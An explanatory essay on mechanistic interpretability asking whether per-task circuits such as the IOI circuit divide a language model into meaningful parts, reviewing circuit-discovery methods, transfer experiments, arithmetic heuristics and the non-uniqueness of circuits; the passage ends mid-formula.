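# Whether per-task circuits are a meaningful decomposition of a language model

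## What is a per-task circuit, and when would such circuits divide up a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, which is roughly like reconstructing a program from its compiled code. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, the network's weights, and no record of what any of them is for. Before researchers can describe the network's parts, they have to decide what the parts are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists how to carve a network "at its joints" as an unsettled question.

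Researchers often divide a language model by task. They pick something the model can do, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that does it. That part is called a per-task circuit. Researchers have described circuits for completing names, comparing years, matching verbs to their subjects, and many other tasks. Even if a circuit accurately describes how the model does one task, the model as a whole may not be made up of such circuits.

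### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and add to that vector in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. A component is one attention head or one whole MLP block.

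The running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and components communicate by reading from it and adding to it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and each adds its own output to the sum, which is why one can treat a head as a separate part. A component in layer 9 can read what a component in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between cancels it.

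This gives the computation graph, in which the nodes are parts of the model and an edge connects two nodes wherever one's output can reach the other's input. Every component adds its output to a shared sum, so it has an edge to every component downstream of it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it, partly because each head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value). The nodes can also be smaller than these components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with between 234 and 1,188 components. When they used the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks as nodes, the same models had between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes.

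A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph that runs from the input to the output. Almost every node connects to almost every later node, so the connections alone give no obvious boundary for a circuit. Any boundary has to be based on how much the connections matter, which must be measured by experiment.

### How researchers find a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure that earlier circuit studies followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, build a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and pick a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They decide how finely to divide the model into the nodes of a graph. Then they remove nodes and edges through repeated experiments until only those the behaviour needs are left. They usually repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or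 level of detail until they are satisfied with the explanation.

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, using sentences generated from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Its main metric was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons why researchers still use IOI. The answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and experimenters can control how the templates vary.

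Each clean prompt needs a corrupted partner, a prompt of the same form on which the model behaves differently. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to", so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the task is to prefer the indirect object to a random name, rather than simply to produce the indirect object.

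With the pairs in hand, the basic experiment is activation patching:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but at one chosen node or edge put in the stored value from the corrupted run.
3. See how far the metric moves.

If cutting an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.9, that edge was carrying information used in the task. If the difference falls only to 3.49, the edge can probably be removed. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates the search. It starts at the output and works backwards, cutting each incoming edge in turn and making the cut permanent if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers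 had found by hand.

Testing every edge this way takes a separate run of the model per edge, which becomes expensive quickly. Edge attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. For an edge from node u to node v, it takes the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the loss (here just the metric with its sign reversed) changes as v's input changes:

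score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Two forward passes and one backward pass then score all the edges at once. But a gradient gives the slope at only one point. If the metric is flat at the clean prompt and falls steeply a little further on, the estimate will be near zero for an edge that matters a lot. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, takes the gradient at each blend, and averages the results. Five blends were enough in their experiments.

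The researcher must then set a cut-off for how much to keep. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. For each prompt, Li and Subramani take the top-scoring nodes, from 1% to 30% of the total, and define the task's circuit as the nodes that recur in at least a set share of the prompts. The scores usually decrease gradually, and a stricter cut-off gives a smaller circuit.

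Wang and colleagues searched largely by hand, working backwards from the logits, and identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads carry out a procedure that a person can follow. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other four groups include Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the right answer's score, and Backup Name Mover Heads, which mostly take over the copying only when an experimenter disables the regular Name Mover Heads. The researchers left the MLP blocks running as normal and did not explain them, although disabling all the MLP blocks after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

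### Testing a circuit

Testing a circuit requires switching off parts of the model, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets a unit's output to zero. This is simple, but the unit may never output zero in normal operation, and later components may rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the unit's output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across them (this head is outputting a name) and removes what varies (which name). Interchange ablation, the kind used in activation patching, replaces the unit's output with its output on another input, so the unit takes a value it can actually have.

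The methods remove different information. When the other input is the "Sally" sentence, the ablation preserves everything the two sentences have in common, including whatever the model does to parse an English clause. Zero ablation removes that too. So a component that handles grammar in general may look irrelevant to IOI under the first method and indispensable under zero ablation, even when both are applied correctly.

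Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour on a task remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the form Mueller and colleagues use, with m for the metric, C for the circuit, G for the full graph and ∅ for the model with every component ablated,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.6, the fully ablated model's is 0.1, and the circuit alone gives 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1), or 0.8. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the model. Values can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits the heads that reduce the logit difference may score higher than the full model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that doesn't subtract the ablated model's score. Their circuit fell short of the model by 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives the often-repeated 87%.

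A faithful circuit can do the job alone. That leaves open whether the model needs it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either does: each is perfectly faithful, and deleting either one changes nothing. Necessity therefore goes the other way and ablates the circuit itself. But removing any large piece of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from a control, a random set drawn from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

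necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

If the intact model scores 90%, and ablating random parts lowers that to 72% while ablating the circuit lowers it to 18%, the circuit's necessity is (72 − 18) / 90, or 0.6. A necessity of zero would mean that ablating the circuit lowers the score no more than ablating a random set of similar parts.

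Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of units they share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 20 components with 10 in common have 30 distinct components between them, so their overlap is 10 / 30, or 0.33, even though each shares half its components with the other. In a model of 200 components, two random sets of 20 would share about two by chance, an overlap of roughly 0.05. Overlap counts every unit equally, so it needs careful interpretation. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits that overlap highly with a reference circuit can still differ in faithfulness, and they conclude that overlap cannot substitute for a measure of faithfulness.

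### Two meanings of "circuit"

The term "circuit" predates its use for individual tasks. In *Zoom In*, a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features joined by the weights between them. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (a particular combination of the values in a layer) that represents one property of the input or of the computation. Their best-known examples are curve detectors, each of which responds to curved edges at one orientation. Researchers can see how the network builds later curve detectors from earlier ones by examining the weights between them, without specifying a task.

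Features do not always correspond to individual neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to, or does, several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too. The problem is worse for connections, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections that one cannot consider separately.

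The proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that features overlap and share units. Lack of room is an obvious reason for this. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and dozens of layers all have to communicate through that stream.

Wang and colleagues explicitly used "circuit" in a coarser sense. Their nodes are whole parts of the architecture, such as attention heads, and their circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Conmy and colleagues adopted the same sense, which is also the one meant in "the circuit for task X". The size of the nodes matters less than how a circuit is identified. A circuit in the 2020 sense is identified by its features and weights, whereas one in the later sense is identified by a task. The model is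 then divided by task, and each circuit's boundary depends on how the task was posed, including the templates, the corrupted partner, the metric and the cut-off. If nodes are polysemantic, two tasks may also use the same head but rely on quite different features inside it.

### What a division into circuits would have to mean

There are good reasons to work by task anyway. Researchers have reverse-engineered some very small models on all of their inputs, but Conmy and colleagues judged this intractable for language models. A sharply defined task gives a circuit that a person might be able to interpret, since 26 heads or 68 edges are few enough to examine one at a time. The evidence is also causal, because researchers intervene on the model and observe the output, whereas much older interpretability work relied on correlations.

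Such circuits also yield predictions. The IOI circuit works by detecting the duplicated name, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that duplicating both names should confuse the model. They added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%. (They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.)

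Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for the hypothesis that language models implement their capabilities through small subnetworks, called circuits. An ideal circuit would perform as well as the model and contain no redundant edges, and removing it would remove the capability. The circuits they tested from real language models fell short of these ideals to varying degrees but were far from random subnetworks.

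These three ideals each concern one circuit and one task. A circuit could meet all three perfectly and still have nearly the same components as the circuit for every other task. To divide up a model, circuits must also separate its parts from each other.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, identified the parts of a complex system by how intensely their elements interact. For example, one can find the groups in a society by charting who talks to whom, regardless of who lives next door. He noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. The residual stream similarly allows such interactions between a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Psych Safety's summary of the essay, also titled *The Architecture of Complexity*, recounts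 his example of heat moving through an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one can study a part without tracing every link to the rest.

Simon also allowed that where one stops subdividing a system is "somewhat arbitrary". Some biologists treat a cell as elementary, while others study it as an enormously complicated system. So having to choose between heads and neurons as nodes does not count against per-task circuits. It would count against them if, at the chosen level of detail, interactions were no weaker across the circuit's boundary than within it.

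Applied to language models, the claim that a model divides into per-task circuits comes to five conditions.

1. A task picks out one computation. The prompts that a researcher files under IOI have to set off the same procedure in the model, and rewording the template should not set off another. Otherwise "the IOI circuit" is an average over several things. One sign to look for is consistency, the degree to which the same units recur in the circuits of single prompts.

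2. The task has one circuit. Researchers who ablate or score differently should end up with much the same subgraph, and there should not be a second, largely separate subgraph that does equally well.

3. Different tasks have different circuits. Overlap between unrelated tasks should be low, and ablating a task's own circuit should hurt that task more than ablating some other task's circuit does, which is the property called specificity.

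4. A part that several circuits share has a role one can describe. "Copies the name it attends to" is such a role, and it would make sense of the same head turning up in other tasks that need a name copied. "Contributes to IOI and also to comparing years" only restates the finding.

5. Removing a circuit removes its behaviour and leaves the others standing. Anyone who hopes to delete a dangerous ability from a model by finding its circuit is relying on this.

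Like near-decomposability, these five conditions hold to a degree, and they can fail separately. If unrelated tasks shared most of their components, the condition that they have different circuits would largely fail, but the model might still divide cleanly into reusable operations, with each task using its own selection of them. The model would then have distinct parts, but tasks would not be what distinguishes them. Clean removal is the most demanding condition, because it depends on what a component does on every input the model might see. A head that contributes a little to IOI may be essential to a behaviour that nobody has written a dataset for yet.

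## Does a task pick out one computation in the model?

Circuit-finding algorithms receive a task only as a dataset, and the researcher decides which prompts go into it. The usual algorithms give each edge e a score s(e; xᵢ) on each prompt xᵢ, then average the scores over all n prompts in the dataset D:

s_D(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(e; xᵢ)

They rank the edges by this average and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that no step in this procedure tests whether the model handles all the prompts the same way. If it doesn't, the procedure still returns a single circuit.

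Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on edge a, which scores 0.8 on them and 0 on the rest, and the other half rely on edge b in the same way. A third edge, c, scores 0.3 on every prompt. The averages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so a two-edge circuit would consist of a and b, even though no prompt relies on both. An edge that scores 0.8 on only one prompt in twenty averages 0.04 and probably drops out. Li and Subramani's procedure keeps the nodes that recur across prompts, so it would also lose a component that only a few prompts use. It too produces one circuit per task.

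The LessWrong post *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* (Kaarel, 2024) suggests that a mismatch between dataset and model is plausibly the default. A dataset may leave out inputs that the model treats the same way as those it includes, and it may group together inputs that the model treats very differently. A "mechanism" here is a computation that the model applies wherever the input calls for it, whatever task the experimenter has in mind. A per-task circuit describes one mechanism only if the dataset happens to match one.

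### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues tested the standard procedure on a dataset they knew to be mixed. One of their tasks was addition, with prompts like "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model has to keep track of what goes with what. If a prompt puts the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 600 addition prompts, 600 entity binding prompts, or 300 of each. Each circuit kept the top 5% of the model's edges. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

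| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task. (A negative value means the circuit does worse than the model with every component ablated.) The mixed circuit does at least as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's own task, and slightly better on entity binding. A researcher who saw only the middle row would have no reason to suspect that there are two mechanisms.

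Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Across the other task pairs, models and scoring methods that Rai and colleagues tried, between 88% and 99% of a mixed circuit's edges came from the two single-task circuits. So the procedure mostly combined parts of the two single-task circuits rather than finding a new mechanism common to both tasks.

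The cut-off probably helped by leaving plenty of room for two mechanisms. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it shows no measurable loss on addition. Llama's graph has on the order of a million edges, so a 5% circuit has tens of thousands. A circuit of 68 edges would have less room, and a mixture might show up as poor faithfulness on one of the tasks.

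### Variants of a single task

Nobody studying addition would include questions about boxes by accident. What matters more for circuit research is whether an ordinary dataset for one task is already a mixture. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The variants keep what the model has to do and change something else:

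- Complexity: three people in an IOI sentence instead of two, or three numbers to add instead of two.
- Syntax: "When John and Mary went to the store" instead of "When Mary and John went to the store", or a question about the eighth box in a list instead of the first.
- Domain: "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names, or coloured boxes in place of lettered ones.

They took two variants that differ in one of these ways, found a circuit on each, and tested each circuit on the other variant. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful there than that variant's own circuit, by more than the noise they estimated from resampling the test prompts. They ran 136 such comparisons in GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a model from Alibaba), leaving out tasks that a model could not do reasonably well.

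| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column, all from IOI and entity binding, are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms, because neither circuit in a pair explains what the model does on the other variant. Some changes of wording evidently don't change the computation, since sequence completion circuits transferred perfectly and no addition pair failed in both directions. However, Rai and colleagues could test addition in only one model and on five pairs.

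The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, mainly because eight box positions alone form 28 pairs. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 one way and four neither way. This split is more even, but still fewer than half the pairs pass.

Most of the failures are one-way, and these are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two may be distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. Addition in Llama fits the first explanation, because a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, while the circuit for two numbers failed on three. Adding three numbers could easily require everything that adding two does and something more, in which case the model has one procedure that it extends for harder inputs. But we cannot tell this apart from partial overlap using a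 transfer score. The score also reduces differences of degree to a pass or a fail, so a small shortfall counts the same as Qwen's drop from 0.93 to 0.27 when the circuit for the first box was tested on questions about the eighth.

Two-way transfer doesn't prove that there is a single mechanism either. If both variants involved the same mixture of mechanisms, each variant's circuit would combine them and would also work on the other variant's prompts.

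Pairs of circuits that fail to transfer in either direction still share most of their edges. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.45 for these pairs, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their edges, against about 70% at 0.54. Some of the difference between circuits would exist anyway, since separate searches can return different circuits even for the same prompts. The failures therefore come from a minority of edges that matter a great deal.

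The box positions also make it doubtful that there is always a definite number of mechanisms. In Qwen, the circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, and overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first position and the eighth. Transfer also weakened with distance. No position marks where one circuit ends and the next begins. One possible explanation is that the model blends mechanisms in proportions that shift along the list. Rai and colleagues cite other work that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where an earlier circuit study had reported one.

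### Sorting the prompts first

Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, leaves the existing algorithms as they are and adds a step before them. The researcher groups prompts that seem to rely on the same computation, then finds a circuit for each group. The version that Rai and colleagues tested does the grouping by clustering:

1. Score every edge on every prompt, but don't average. Each prompt now has its own list of scores, with about ten thousand entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.
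2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that together carry 99% of the total score. This reduces the list to a yes or no for each edge.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each item with the nearest group centre. The number of groups comes either from a statistic that compares the clusters with those in structureless data, or from the researcher.
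5. Run an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on each group.

In all three mixtures of different tasks that Rai and colleagues tried, no cluster contained prompts from more than one task. In GPT-2 small, the mixture of IOI and sequence completion split into seven clusters, four with only IOI prompts and three with only sequence-completion prompts. The sequence-completion circuits were close to useless on almost all the IOI prompts, and vice versa. When the prompts were divided at random instead, every group contained both tasks and produced a circuit faithful to both.

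Within a task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits from these clusters separated the variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split.

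The method therefore recovers large differences but is unreliable on subtle ones. It also depends on choices that the model does not determine. In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written, because the statistic for choosing the number of clusters split the prompts too finely. Someone with an unlabelled dataset would not know how many variants it contained. The method also assumes that edge scores, which are estimated from gradients, reflect how the model computes its answer. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster and what to do with a cluster that nobody can describe.

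### Two ways of finding Mary

The standard IOI dataset includes sentences that name the indirect object first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave...") and sentences that name it second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave..."). Researchers label these ABBA and BABA after the order of the names, where A is the indirect object. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the two orders.

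The ACC++ method traces why an attention head attends where it does. A head attends from one token to another when the vectors at the two positions match along certain directions, which the head's weights determine. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of those directions. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that wrote those signals, working back through the model. The method needs no corrupted prompts, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose them, but someone still has to set the threshold.

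Franco and colleagues applied this to IOI prompts in both orders and 15 different wordings, kept those the model got right, and clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from EleutherAI, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording. An experimenter could not have known from the definition of IOI which of these differences to control for.

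The two families in GPT-2 small have much in common, including their use of head 9 in layer 9, one of the Name Mover Heads, but this head receives very different signals in each. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and another head writes a matching signal at "to". The Name Mover attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In an ABBA sentence, the right name is the first of the pair, so the same marker would point to the wrong person. The signals there carry more general cues about parallel and repeated structure.

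GPT-2 small can therefore be said to have one IOI circuit or two. The families' components are similar enough that a single diagram could cover both, but the model finds the name in two ways if circuits are distinguished by what the components send one another. Franco and colleagues saw the same pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used common components, and their circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

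The descriptions of the signals are less well supported than the clusters. A language model wrote the descriptions and judged how well they fitted. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether the description did better on relevant text than on random text. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, 31% passed. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so each circuit omits some of the earlier computation.

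### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside the components of an arithmetic circuit and found a much less unified mechanism than addition's relatively good transfer between variants might suggest.

The main experiments used Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" for the four basic arithmetic operations. At the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuit is simple. A few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the middle and later layers raise the score of the right answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, which by the usual standard would be enough to accept it as the explanation of how the model does arithmetic.

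Nikankin and colleagues then measured the effect of each neuron in those MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of them follow a simple rule about the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within some interval. The model answers 226 − 68 by combining several unrelated rules, each of which adds a little to the score of "158", and together they make that score the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

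They ablated all the neurons of one type at a time to check that the rules matter. Accuracy on prompts covered by that type's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. The loss was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer. In a second test, they used the numbers in a prompt to predict which neurons the model would need to answer it, and ablated those. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply to the prompt.

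226 − 68 and 700 − 31 pass through the same MLP blocks but use different neurons within them. About 45% of the important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations are unique to that operation, and Nikankin and colleagues treated arithmetic as four circuits. This fits with the transfer results, since Rai and colleagues used whole MLP blocks as nodes, and at that level two calculations that use different rules in the same block look identical.

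The last step can fairly be described as a single procedure that adds up contributions from many small rules, with only the rules changing. But this makes "one computation" a very weak condition, because almost anything an MLP block does is a sum over neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also concede that they defined the types of rule themselves, by looking for patterns a person could recognise, so these types may not match the model's own divisions. The models they studied read a number like 226 as one token, and a model that reads single digits might use something closer to the method taught at school.

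### Where would a list of tasks come from?

Each of these experiments starts with a task someone had already identified. Dividing a whole model by task would require a list of everything it does, and no such list exists. Predicting text from the internet takes a huge number of skills, many of which have no name.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to derive the list from a model. They conjecture that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, each a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill that a model either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a model learns them roughly in order of usefulness.

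The idea was meant to explain why a model's average error falls so smoothly with size. Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), with α > 0. A model that has learned only the first n quanta still makes the errors that the remaining quanta would have prevented. Adding up the shares of those remaining quanta gives an excess error proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, and error falls as a power of size, as researchers observe. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks to show that this can happen. Their small networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average over all of them improved smoothly.

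To look for quanta in a real language model, they clustered predictions by gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to improve a prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, computed the gradient for each, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and grouped tokens whose gradients were close. Many of the clusters made sense. Most involved predicting the same token for the same reason, and some were more abstract, such as one in which the model predicts the next number in a numbered sequence.

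This avoids relying on the experimenter to choose the tasks, and researchers have since used similar clustering to find behaviours automatically and build circuits out of features for them. But the resulting list has serious problems. The clustering puts each token in one group, which assumes that a single quantum is responsible for it. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes, which under their theory means that most tokens draw on several quanta. They still had to choose the number of clusters, 400 in their main examples. And a cluster is a set of examples, so it doesn't identify which part of the model is responsible.

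The theory also predicts how quickly cluster sizes should fall off, but the test was inconclusive. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the predicted slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The paper says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might explain the same data more simply. If learning is smooth, there may be no fixed list of discrete parts to recover.

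Kaarel's post starts from a looser idea, that tasks can be more or less closely related. It pictures a model as a set of simple algorithms together with something that decides which to run, and proposes arranging tasks in a tree where nearby tasks share more computation. One of its suggested measures of distance uses ablation. Ablate each component in turn, record how much this changes performance on task A and on task B, and collect the results in two lists, v_A and v_B. The distance given in *A starting point for making sense of task structure* is then

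d(A, B) = 1 − (v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖ ‖v_B‖)

which is 0 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 1 if the tasks depend on entirely different ones. Some of the other measures in the post work on single inputs, so a researcher could cluster inputs with them and let the tasks emerge. The post reports no experiments and warns that any of its measures might fail to capture a reasonable kind of similarity. A commenter also doubts that there is a hard line between deciding which task to do and doing it.

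The post raises a specific problem for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which preserves whatever is constant across the prompts. If some part of GPT-2 small recognises that a sentence calls for an indirect object, its output would hardly vary, so mean ablation would make it look irrelevant. Kaarel adds that this missing part could be more complicated than the circuit. A circuit found this way describes how the model handles an IOI sentence, but may leave out how the model recognises one.

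Without a list, researchers choose convenient tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* says that IOI had "the right shape" for its purposes and was attractive partly because others had already studied it. The other experiments also filter their material. Nikankin and colleagues kept only sums that the model got right and whose numbers were single tokens. Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, and Rai and colleagues left addition out for two of their three models. Even Michaud and colleagues, who set out to avoid picking tasks, clustered only predictions that the model made with near certainty. Such predictions are the most common kind, but they contribute little to the model's average error, which comes mostly from tokens it predicts poorly.

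Each filter is defensible, since we can't explain how a model does something it fails to do, and one-token answers are far easier to measure. Together they favour short, repetitive prompts with one right answer, where researchers are most likely to find a single clean circuit. IOI sentences are about as uniform as language data gets, yet GPT-2 small still handles them in at least two ways. A broad category such as "summarising an article" is much less likely to correspond to one computation.

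## Does each task have a single circuit?

Even if a model handles all of a task's prompts the same way, more than one subgraph might reproduce its answers. Researchers usually stop at the first subgraph that passes their tests, so they would not notice a second.

In a small enough network, one can test every subgraph by running it with all other neurons and connections deleted. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks that compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 subgraphs computed XOR without error.

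They then tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in it. The gates had to fit the neurons' outputs on every input. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. A neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. It computes OR if outputs above 0.25 count as true, but AND if the threshold is 0.75.

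Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out each step. They changed a step's value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to neurons in 159 different ways.

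The number of explanations, meaning combinations of a circuit and a reading, grew quickly with network size. The median rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more, so we can't predict from them how many circuits it would have for one task.

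### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, which the function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. The loss is lower when the circuit answers correctly, when it is small, and when the rest of the model fails at the task without it. To find a second circuit, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges from R, the set they had already found:

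L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(lₑ)

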